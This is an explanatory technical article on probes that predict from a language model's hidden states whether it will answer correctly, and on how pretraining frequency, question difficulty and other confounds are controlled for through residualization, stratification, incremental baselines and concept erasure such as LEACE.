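# Controlling for pretraining frequency and question difficulty in probes that predict whether a language model will answer correctly

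## What correctness probes predict, and why features of the question get in the way

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity, rather than the wording of its answer, to predict whether the answer to a question is or will be correct. When the goal is to detect wrong answers, researchers usually call it a hallucination probe, a hallucination being a fluent but false answer. A probe can flag a likely wrong answer using little compute, so that a system can look up the fact or pass the question to a stronger model. Probes are also of scientific interest, because one that works might mean that the model stores some information about which facts it has learned and which it hasn't.

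Questions differ in difficulty, and much of that difference is visible in the question itself. Most people can tell that a language model is more likely to know Albert Einstein's year of birth than a minor film-maker's, even without access to the model. A probe could perform well in the same way. A property of the question that is related to both the probe's output and correctness is a confound, and much of the disagreement about these probes is about how much of their performance such properties explain.

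### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer updates a token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can carry the question's subject and topic, the kind of answer it calls for, and perhaps some trace of whether the model has stored the answer.

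A probe tests whether a particular piece of information is recoverable from that vector. A linear probe is about the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, give a clear recipe, which they applied to eight models of two to thirteen billion parameters:

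1. Put each question to the model. Teplica and colleagues did this 32 times per question, with five worked examples in the prompt to fix the answer format.
2. Mark the answers. They counted an answer as right if it contained a correct answer anywhere in its text.
3. Save the hidden state at the last token of the question. They took it from the last layer; other researchers try several layers and keep the best.
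4. Fit the logistic regression on most of the questions and test it on the rest. They used between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per dataset and held back a fifth.

The probe is trained to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, so a question the model gets right 47% of the time should score 0.47. A simpler variant uses one answer per question, labeled 1 if correct and 0 if not. Both need to be tested on new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few thousand training labels by chance.

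*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes for studying the layers of neural networks. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) applied them to correctness, using an extra output that estimated, at the question's last token, the probability that the model knew the answer. Several groups applied the idea to open models in 2023 and 2024.

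A classifier can recover a fact from a model's hidden state even if the model doesn't use it, so it is unclear what a successful probe proves. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, called the inference from good probing performance "less obvious" than it looks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

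### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose a model answers five questions. The probe scores its three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The probe orders five of these pairs correctly and fails on the one where the right answer scored 0.4 and the wrong answer 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that gives every question the same score gets 0.5, which is chance, because a tie counts as half a success.

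AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks answers, so it requires no cut-off, and a probe doesn't score highly just because the model is nearly always right. But AUROC compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and the two usually come from different questions. Anything that separates easy questions from hard ones therefore raises the score.

### A probe that needs only the question

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran about the plainest version of the experiment. They took six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, saved the hidden state at the end of each question before the model had produced a single token of its answer, and then let the model answer. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states of the questions answered correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$), averaged those of the questions answered wrongly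 ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and took the difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ as a direction. With $\mu$ as the midpoint between the two averages, a new question's score is its position along that direction:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions, after setting aside 10,000 of them to choose the best layer. They then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and, without refitting, on five further sets: birth years of notable people, the countries cities are in, Olympic gold medals, short sums, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. All the questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses rare.

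For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone, using an embedding (a vector that summarises a text's meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. This text classifier learned from the same right-or-wrong labels but had no access to the answering model's hidden states. The ranges below are across the six models, with logistic regression as the text classifier.

| Test set | AUROC, hidden-state direction | AUROC, question text only |
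|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Short sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models, and a stronger version built from decision trees beat it for all six, scoring 0.83 to 0.90. Outside TriviaQA, the direction did better for every model on questions about people, cities and sums, and for five of the six on questions about medals, where some margins were small. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence that the question's surface features lack.

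GSM8K is the exception, with scores close to chance. This looks like a failure of transfer rather than a lack of information in the hidden states about whether the model will answer maths questions correctly. When Cencerrado and colleagues fitted the direction on GSM8K itself, its accuracy rose from about 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) did better still by training logistic probes directly on mathematics. For one small maths model, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across three test sets, including GSM8K, compared with 0.61 for question length alone.

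### Two explanations of one score

So a probe gets 0.80 on trivia. What has it picked up?

A probe that predicts correctness may have picked up something about the particular model, such as that it has the fact stored or that it is failing to retrieve it. Or the probe may have picked up something that any careful reader could tell from the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call these model-side and question-side information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between private information, which is specific to one model, and public information, which is available to any model that processes the question. A hidden state contains both kinds, and the probe's AUROC doesn't separate them.

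An invented example shows how well a probe can predict correctness from information about the question alone. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 about famous subjects and 50 about obscure ones, and gets 40 of the famous ones and 10 of the obscure ones right. A probe that responds only to fame gives every famous question a score of 1 and every obscure question a score of 0.

Pairing each of the 50 right answers with each of the 50 wrong ones gives 2,500 pairs. In 1,600 of them (40 × 40), the right answer concerns a famous subject and the wrong answer an obscure one, so the probe orders the pair correctly. In 100 (10 × 10), the right answer concerns the obscure subject, and the probe orders the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 800, both subjects are famous or both are obscure, so the probe scores them equally and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,600 + 400) / 2,500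 = 0.80, in the upper part of the range that Cencerrado and colleagues report for TriviaQA.

The gap in accuracy doesn't have to be that wide. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the famous questions and a share $b$ of the obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, the fame-only probe gets

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2\,(a + b)(2 - a - b)}$$

Accuracies of 70% and 30% give 0.70; 90% and 50% give 0.74.

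A second probe tracks the model's knowledge imperfectly. It gives a high score to 80% of the questions that the model gets right and to 20% of those that it gets wrong, whatever the subject. Its AUROC over all 100 questions is also 0.80. The two probes' AUROCs differ only when they are computed within each group.

| Invented probe | All 100 questions | 50 famous | 50 obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to fame | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
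| Tracks the model's knowledge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On a service where every question was obscure, the fame-only probe would not help predict which answers were wrong, despite its 0.80 on the benchmark.

Real probes probably respond both to whether the model can answer and to features of the question, and there is some evidence for each. On the model side, Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and that these questions fell at the far negative end of the probe's direction, below ordinary wrong answers. Teplica and colleagues blanked out the tokens naming the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states at one place at a time. The model's probability of producing the right answer and the probe's output largely recovered together, which they take as evidence that confidence comes from the same machinery that answers the question.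 Neither finding rules out a probe that responds to fame, because "I don't know" replies could also be more common for obscure subjects, and blanking out a name removes information about the subject's fame along with the facts attached to the name.

Features of the question also help predict correctness. Among the notable people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and an actor and a film-maker who are far less well known had the lowest. Seo and colleagues predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly from the question alone, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. They used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is far too small to store many facts. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on a different model's hidden states. On the full test sets, these did about as well as probes on the answering model's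 own hidden states in most comparisons.

Cencerrado and colleagues rely mainly on transfer from TriviaQA to other datasets as evidence for a model-side signal. Transfer rules out cues peculiar to TriviaQA but not fame, because people and cities also vary in fame, and a direction that ranked trivia by fame should carry over to both. Fame can't explain the success on short arithmetic problems, but visible difficulty could, since 5 plus 2 is plainly easier than 531 times 955. The text classifier transfers poorly, but this may only mean that a general-purpose embedding ties fame and difficulty too closely to topic. The transfer result is therefore some evidence for a model-side signal, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

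Even a purely model-side signal may reflect what the model believes rather than what it knows, so it might not indicate correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where a model confidently rejected its own right answer or endorsed its own wrong one. In all eight tests across subject areas, directions fitted only on right-versus-wrong labels followed the model's judgement instead of the truth.

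### The features to rule out

Fame is one confound among several, and they fall into four families.

- **Length.** In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of the prompt alone predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, against 0.881 for the hidden states.
- **Answer type and domain.** A blind guess at a two-way choice is right half the time and a blind guess at an open question almost never, while a model that is strong in science and weak in history gives its probe a reason to score questions by subject.
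- **Pretraining frequency.** The number of times a person, place or fact occurred in the text a model was trained on is the measurable quantity behind "fame", and researchers mostly approximate it with a stand-in such as Wikipedia page views.
- **Rated difficulty.** How hard people find a question is itself recoverable from hidden states: *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems with a rank correlation of up to 0.88.

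If a feature has only two values, splitting the questions into groups is enough to control for it. Page views and difficulty ratings are continuous and correlated with each other, so researchers use regression to estimate what these features predict and then examine the remainder. How much of a probe's accuracy is in that remainder depends partly on how well the features are measured. With a crude proxy for frequency, some of frequency's effect stays in the remainder and can be mistaken for self-knowledge. The result also depends on how frequency affects the model's accuracy. Models tend to answer more accurately about famous subjects because their training data contains more text about those subjects, so controlling for fame can remove part of the knowledge that the probe was supposed to detect.

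## What it means to regress a feature out of a probe

A researcher who reports controlling for prompt length may have removed length from the hidden states and trained a probe on what was left, trained the probe as usual and then removed length from its score, measured how much the hidden states add to a prediction from length alone, or compared only prompts of similar length. In *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, a guide for psychologists, Rohrer (2018) notes that control procedures can look quite different and still serve the same purpose of removing the association that a common cause creates between two variables. Their results aren't interchangeable, however. The invented probe that tracks a model's knowledge, with its AUROC of 0.80, gets 0.70 under one of these procedures and 0.80 under another.

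### Four ways to control

Two of the procedures use residuals. A linear regression of one quantity on another fits the straight line that minimizes total squared error, and a residual is an observed value minus the line's prediction. For question $i$, let $h_i$ be the hidden state (a list of $d$ numbers), $s_i$ the probe's score, $y_i$ the correctness of the answer (1 or 0), and $c_i$ the confound. A tilde marks a residual.

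To residualize the hidden states, a researcher regresses each of the $d$ dimensions on the confound and trains a new probe on the residuals:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij} - (\hat a_j + \hat b_j c_i), \qquad j = 1, \dots, d$$

A probe's score after a confound is regressed out estimates how well the probe could do if the hidden states held no linear trace of that confound. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco regressed prompt length out of 2,560 hidden-state dimensions for 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco fit the regressions on the training tasks only, then subtracted their predictions from the hidden states for both training and test tasks. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842.

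To residualize the score, the researcher leaves the trained probe alone and corrects its output:

$$\tilde s_i = s_i - (\hat a + \hat b\, c_i)$$

The AUROC of $\tilde s$ measures how well this particular probe ranks answers once its score no longer rises or falls with the confound. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, working on hard mathematics problems. It regresses five variables out of the probe's log odds: the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty, its source, the length of the answer and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger.

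These two procedures are closer than they look. If a linear probe keeps its weights $w$, then applying them to the residualized hidden states gives

$$w \cdot \tilde h_i = w \cdot h_i - \big(w \cdot \hat a + (w \cdot \hat b)\, c_i\big)$$

and the part in brackets is the regression line of the score on the confound (up to the probe's constant). So $w \cdot \tilde h_i$ is just $\tilde s_i$, and the whole difference comes from retraining. A retrained probe can put weight on directions that the original probe neglected because length made them redundant. Residualizing the hidden states should therefore usually leave a higher AUROC than residualizing the score.

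The third procedure removes nothing. The researcher fits a baseline on the question features, fits it again with the hidden states (or the probe's score) added, and reports the gain:

$$\text{baseline: } \log\frac{P(y_i = 1)}{P(y_i = 0)} = \alpha + \gamma \cdot c_i \qquad\quad \text{full: } \log\frac{P(y_i = 1)}{P(y_i = 0)} = \alpha + \gamma \cdot c_i + w \cdot h_i$$

$$\text{increment} = \text{AUROC}(\text{full}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

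The practical question is whether someone who already has the question features would predict better by also reading the hidden states. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) read the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model over its first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The hidden states added 0.153 to a baseline that held only the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. They added 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, when the baseline also included six facts about the puzzle, such as its prompt length and the number of proof steps it needed. Kirin concludes that question features predict much of what the probe predicts, but declines to say what share of the probe's information is difficulty.

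One way to get an increment wrong is to compress the hidden states together with surface features of the answer, such as its length and the probabilities of its tokens, before fitting the full model. Kirin did this in earlier versions of the work. With 24,576 hidden dimensions and only a handful of features, the features kept 0.011% of the weight, so the full model behaved like one fitted to the hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the features afterwards fixed this.

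The other mistake is to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's and read the difference as what the hidden states add. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) defines its measure as the probe's peak score minus that of the strongest baseline built from prompt features. This is a demanding test of which predictor is better, but the difference can be zero even when the two hold different information. In Kirin's data, the hidden states alone reach 0.683 and the baseline alone reaches 0.681, a difference of 0.002, but together they reach 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline.

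Studies also report increments on different scales. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' self-assessments, controls for length and rated difficulty and reports the change in McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$. This is $1 - \ln L / \ln L_0$, where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and $L_0$ is the likelihood under a model with only a constant. A gain of 0.05 in pseudo-$R^2$ is not equivalent to the same gain in AUROC.

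The last procedure is to stratify: to compare only questions on which the confound takes the same value, $k$.

$$\text{AUROC}_k = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0,\; c_i = c_j = k)$$

Ties count as half, as before, and the researcher can average over strata in proportion to the number of pairs in each. The average shows whether the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones within a stratum, and it does not assume a linear relationship. In a benchmark that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are nearly the same label. *Geometry of Confabulation* therefore includes obscure facts from before the cutoff, which the model often gets wrong, and in one test it fits the probe on a single stratum, the pre-cutoff questions.

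Stratifying quickly reduces the data available for each comparison. Subhnil and colleagues checked whether their probe misses failed reasoning attempts that became unrecoverable partway through more often than those that stayed recoverable at every point they checked. They split the attempts by the best chance of success measured at any point and by thirds of length, and kept only the cells with at least 30 recoverable attempts. Out of tens of thousands of failed attempts, this left five cells for the smaller model and eight for the larger. The probe missed unrecoverable attempts more often in 12 of the 13 cells. The finest possible stratification compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

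### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Why should subtracting a regression line from the score have anything to do with adding the confound to a model? In linear regression the two are equivalent, and the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem says exactly how. Suppose a researcher fits correctness on the score and the confound together:

$$y_i = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta s_i + \hat\gamma c_i + \hat e_i$$

According to the theorem, the researcher would get the same $\hat\beta$ by regressing the score on the confound, keeping the residual $\tilde s$, and regressing correctness on that residual alone. Residualizing correctness as well changes nothing:

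$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde s_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \tilde s_i^2} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde s_i\, \tilde y_i}{\sum_i \tilde s_i^2}$$

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, stresses the asymmetry: residualizing the predictor is crucial and residualizing the outcome is not.

The proof uses the fact that least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every predictor. We multiply each term of the regression above by $\tilde s_i$ and sum over the questions.

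- The constant drops out, because $\tilde s$ sums to zero.
- The confound drops out, because $\tilde s$ is uncorrelated with it.
- The error $\hat e$ drops out, because it is uncorrelated with both $s$ and $c$, and $\tilde s$ is built from nothing else.

That leaves $\sum \tilde s_i y_i = \hat\beta \sum \tilde s_i s_i$. The sum on the right equals $\sum \tilde s_i^2$, because $s$ differs from $\tilde s$ only by a straight-line function of $c$. Residualizing $y$ subtracts another straight-line function of $c$, which also contributes zero to the sum on the left.

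*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) calls this result a fact of pure linear algebra and traces it in statistics to 1907. It holds in any dataset because the argument doesn't depend on probability or causes. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) therefore warns against taking the phrase "holding the confound constant" too literally, since the algebra doesn't actually fix the confound's value. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends ordinary regression here only when the control variables are few relative to the observations. Controlling for prompt length alone across several hundred tasks is fine, but a text embedding with a thousand dimensions would need a penalised regression or compression first.

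Most correctness probes use logistic regression, for which the equivalence is only approximate. The residual in logistic regression is $y_i$ minus a predicted probability, which is an S-shaped function of the score and the confound together, so multiplying by $\tilde s$ no longer makes the confound drop out.

An invented example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Let the score $s$ and the confound $c$ be independent, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the log odds of a right answer be $s + 2c$. A logistic regression that includes both gives the score a coefficient of 1. Residualizing the score on the confound doesn't change it, because the two are independent, but a logistic regression on the score alone gives a coefficient of 0.45. When $s = +1$, the model is right 95% of the time if $c = +1$ and 27% of the time if $c = -1$. That averages to 61%, and the log odds of 61% are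 0.45. A linear regression would give the score the same coefficient with or without the confound.

AUROC is further still from the theorem, because a ranking has no sums of squares to split.

### One set of correlations, worked through

Take a probe whose score correlates 0.5 with correctness and 0.6 with a confound, and let the confound correlate 0.5 with correctness.

The route through the confound accounts for a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between the score and correctness, which leaves 0.2. That 0.2 is a covariance, and turning it back into a correlation means dividing by the spread of whatever variables remain. Residualizing the score removes 0.6² = 36% of its variance and leaves 64%, a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation between the residualized score and correctness is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Statisticians call this the semipartial correlation:

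$$r_{y\tilde s} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sc}\, r_{cy}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{sc}^2}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.36}} = 0.25$$

If the researcher residualizes correctness too, it keeps 75% of its variance, and the correlation between the two residuals is the partial correlation:

$$r_{\tilde y\tilde s} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sc}\, r_{cy}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{sc}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{cy}^2}} = \frac{0.2}{0.8 \times 0.866} = 0.289$$

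The regression coefficient is 0.2/0.64 = 0.3125 in both cases, as the theorem requires. The correlations differ because the semipartial correlation (0.25) divides by all the variation in correctness, while the partial correlation (0.289) divides by only the variation the confound leaves unexplained. Neither is more correct, but readers need to know which one a researcher has reported. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses partial correlations to separate the frequency of an entity from the frequency of the name a question uses for it. Scoring a residualized probe by AUROC corresponds to the semipartial correlation because it leaves the labels unchanged, whereas residualized labels would no longer be 0 or 1.

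The numerator can also be negative. If a score correlates 0.5 with correctness and 0.8 with a confound, and the confound correlates 0.7 with correctness, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.06. *Linear Model and Extensions* treats this reversal of sign as a form of Simpson's paradox. In a probe, it could produce a residualized AUROC slightly below 0.5, even though the raw probe is clearly useful.

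In the worked example, squaring the correlations gives shares of variance. The confound and the score each explain 0.25 of the variance in correctness on their own. Together they explain 0.3125, so the score adds 0.0625 to what the confound explains. This increment is the square of the semipartial correlation, 0.25. In linear regression, residualizing the score and measuring the increment therefore give equivalent results, the first as a correlation and the second as its square.

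Of the 0.25 of variance that the probe explains, 0.0625 is variance that the confound doesn't explain. Either variable could explain the other 0.1875, and the correlations don't determine which one it should be attributed to. The probe's small added contribution is not a reason to attribute it to the confound, because the confound also adds only 0.0625 to what the probe explains, and the same reasoning would attribute the shared variance to the probe.

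### Why a fall in AUROC is not a share

In Subhnil and colleagues' study, the smaller model's probe had an AUROC 0.314 above chance, and residualizing lowered it by 0.085. This 27% reduction in above-chance AUROC could also be misread as the share of the probe's skill that the five variables account for.

The 100 invented questions from before can test this reading. The model answers 40 of the 50 famous questions correctly and 10 of the 50 obscure ones. Because fame is a category here, regressing it out of a probe's score subtracts each group's average score. The first two of the three probes are limiting cases. The first copies fame exactly. The second, which is new, is independent of fame and gives high scores to half the questions in each group. Among the famous questions, it gives high scores to 60% of those the model gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. Among the obscure ones,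 the figures are 90% and 40%. The third probe tracks knowledge, and in both groups it gives high scores to 80% of the questions the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong.

| Invented probe | Raw AUROC | Score residualized on fame | Increment over fame alone | Within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of fame | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Independent of fame | 0.66 | 0.66 | +0.08 | 0.75 |
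| Tracks the model's knowledge | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |

The reading probably appeals to people partly because the limiting cases seem to support it. The copy loses everything above chance, which gives a "share due to fame" of 100%, and the independent probe loses nothing, which gives a share of 0%.

Regressing out fame gives a misleading result for the probe that tracks knowledge. How often this probe gives a high score depends only on whether the model is right, not on whether the question is famous. Yet the regression removes about 0.10 of its 0.30 above chance, which would make fame responsible for roughly a third of its skill. The probe's average score is 0.68 for famous questions and 0.32 for obscure ones because the model gets more of the famous ones right, but the regression attributes this gap to fame and subtracts it. If the probe gave high scores to both a right answer about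 a famous subject and a wrong answer about an obscure one, the two tied before the subtraction, and the wrong answer ranks first after it. Of the 2,500 pairs, 512 go from a tie to the wrong order and only 32 go from a tie to the right one.

A fall of the size that Subhnil and colleagues found can occur both in a probe that relies heavily on the confound and in one that makes no use of it except through correctness itself, so the fall alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

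To give high scores equally often in both groups, the independent probe has to give low scores to some famous questions that the model gets right and high scores to some obscure ones that it gets wrong. A score that tracks correctness well will normally also correlate with whatever causes correctness. Residualizing forces that correlation to zero, which makes the score worse.

The stronger the cause, the higher the price. Suppose every question has some degree of ease for the model, the model gets the easier half right, and fame correlates 0.8 with ease. A probe that measured ease without error would have an AUROC of 1. After residualizing on fame, its score correlates $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with ease, and if the quantities are jointly normal, its AUROC becomes

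$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{0.6}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.78$$

This is a loss of 0.22 for a flawless probe. The limit doesn't apply to every probe. One that output exactly 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would keep its AUROC of 1 in the famous-and-obscure example, because subtracting a group average between 0 and 1 leaves right answers above zero and wrong answers below. Real probes give graded and sometimes mistaken scores, and their AUROC does fall.

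This affects how to read the AUROC that remains after residualization, as well as the drop. Di Cicco describes residualization as separating what prompt length can account for from what is "genuinely the representation's own", and asks the residualized probe to beat a classifier that uses length alone (0.842 against 0.657). That test is stricter than necessary, because a residualized AUROC reliably above 0.5 is already evidence that the probe contains information beyond a linear function of the confound. For example, the knowledge-tracking probe scores 0.70 after residualization, below the 0.80 that fame achieves alone, but it still adds 0.10 when combined with fame.

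Calling what remains after the regression "the representation's own" is an overstatement, because it can still contain every confound the researcher left out and traces of any that were measured badly. The regression may also remove knowledge along with the confounds.

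## How residualization can leave the confound in, or put new information in

Regressing prompt length out of a model's hidden states guarantees only that the residuals are uncorrelated with prompt length, however well the researcher has measured it. The residuals can still contain a good deal of information about length, and subtracting the regression's predictions can even add such information to hidden states that had none.

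### Curved and interacting effects

Suppose a third of prompts are short, a third medium and a third long, coded −1, 0 and 1, and one dimension of the hidden state is 1 for medium prompts and 0 for the rest. This dimension depends only on length, but its correlation with length is zero because short and long prompts balance out. Regressing the dimension on length therefore gives a slope of zero, and residualization subtracts only a constant. If the model gets 80% of the medium prompts right and 50% of the others, a linear probe on the residualized dimension has an AUROC of 0.64 using only information about length.

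A linear probe can still pick up a nonlinear effect of length if a dimension of the hidden state is a nonlinear function of length. Di Cicco's linear code-correctness probe kept an AUROC of 0.842 after a linear regression on prompt length, which rules out linear effects of length but not nonlinear ones.

Residualization can also leave interactions in the data in the same way. A dimension might rise with a subject's page views in science questions and fall with them in history questions. The slope over all questions is then close to zero, so the regression leaves both effects in place. A linear probe may gain little from such a dimension, but a small neural network could infer the topic from other dimensions and flip the sign for history questions.

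The usual fix is to add terms to the regression, such as squared terms, a separate level for each tenth of the confound's range, or products of the confound with the subject area. With a separate level for each of the three lengths, the residual in the example is zero for every prompt. Each added term adds another coefficient per hidden-state dimension, which matters when there are only a few hundred questions. A quick check is to plot the average residualized score in each tenth of the confound's range. If the line isn't flat, the score still depends on the confound.

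### Linear concept erasure

Removing gender or race from a model's representations, known as concept erasure, poses the same problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes how the linear methods developed. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. R-LACE treats erasure as a game between the eraser and a linear classifier. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced these searches with a formula.

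For a single confound, LEACE is a small change to the regression from the previous section. Let $\sigma$ be the list of covariances between each hidden-state dimension and the confound $c$, and let $\hat c(h)$ be the best linear prediction of the confound from the hidden state. Then

$$\text{regression: } \tilde h = h - \frac{\sigma}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,(c - \bar c) \qquad\quad \text{LEACE: } \tilde h = h - \frac{\sigma}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)}\,(\hat c(h) - \bar c)$$

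up to a constant. LEACE regresses out the model's linear trace of the confound instead of the confound itself, so it doesn't need to know the confound's value for a new question. Belrose and colleagues also show that if the value is known, the smallest edit that brings every covariance to zero is the ordinary regression residual plus a constant. Residualizing hidden states one dimension at a time is therefore already a form of concept erasure.

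LEACE also deletes fewer dimensions than INLP. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 and a classifier could still partly predict the tags.

The guarantee is strongest for a confound with categories, such as answer type. After LEACE, every category has the same average hidden state, and no linear classifier can predict the category with a lower log loss, or any other convex loss, than a constant guess. This is because a linear classifier's average loss on a category is at least its loss at that category's average hidden state. Since the averages are all equal, the classifier would do at least as well by giving every question the output it gives at that shared average.

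For a continuous confound such as page views, the guarantee covers only squared error. A linear model can't predict page views with lower squared error than always guessing the average, but a linear classifier might still pick out the questions in the middle of the range, as in the example of medium-length prompts.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' 768-dimensional representations of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and then tried to recover the erased attribute.

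| Classifier trained on the erased representations | AUROC for the erased attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that erasure worked. The slight excess in the second row comes from estimation error. He and colleagues calculate that the squared size of the trace left on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. They had roughly 120 images per dimension. A study of correctness probes with 4,096 dimensions and a few thousand questions has about one question per dimension, so its trace could be far larger.

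The matching check for a correctness probe is to train a neural network to predict the confound from the residuals, then test the network on new questions. If it succeeds, a nonlinear probe could be using the confound. For a linear probe, this result is only a warning, because a linear probe may be unable to use much of the information the network uses.

Removing the nonlinear trace as well is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can hide a concept from every possible probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. Simai and colleagues train one network to compress a representation into a form independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the original from that form and the concept's value. They prove that perfect independence and perfect rebuilding would be enough to remove the concept and keep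 the other useful information, but the proof assumes that this information is independent of the concept. That assumption fits pretraining frequency badly, because what a model knows about a subject depends on how often the subject appeared in its training text.

### Confound leakage

Besides failing to remove a confound, regression can put one into features that did not contain it, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage*.

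When a feature is always 0 or 1 and the confound has two groups, regressing out the confound means subtracting each group's average from the feature. If the averages are 0.50 and 0.51, the first group's values become −0.50 and 0.50, and the second group's become −0.51 and 0.49. The original feature contained almost no information about the group, but the residual identifies it exactly. A decision tree, which predicts using a series of cut-offs, can recover the group with three cuts. This also works on test data, because the researcher subtracts the same two averages there. A linear model can't recover the group from the residual, because both groups now average zero.

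Leakage can also come from a distribution's shape. If one group's values form two peaks and the other's form one, subtracting each group's average can move the single peak into the gap between the other two. The groups then have the same average but overlap less than before.

Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the most extreme confound available, the target itself. They used bank records to predict which customers would open a term deposit. After they regressed the target out of the features, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although this step ought to make the target harder to predict. The features had barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

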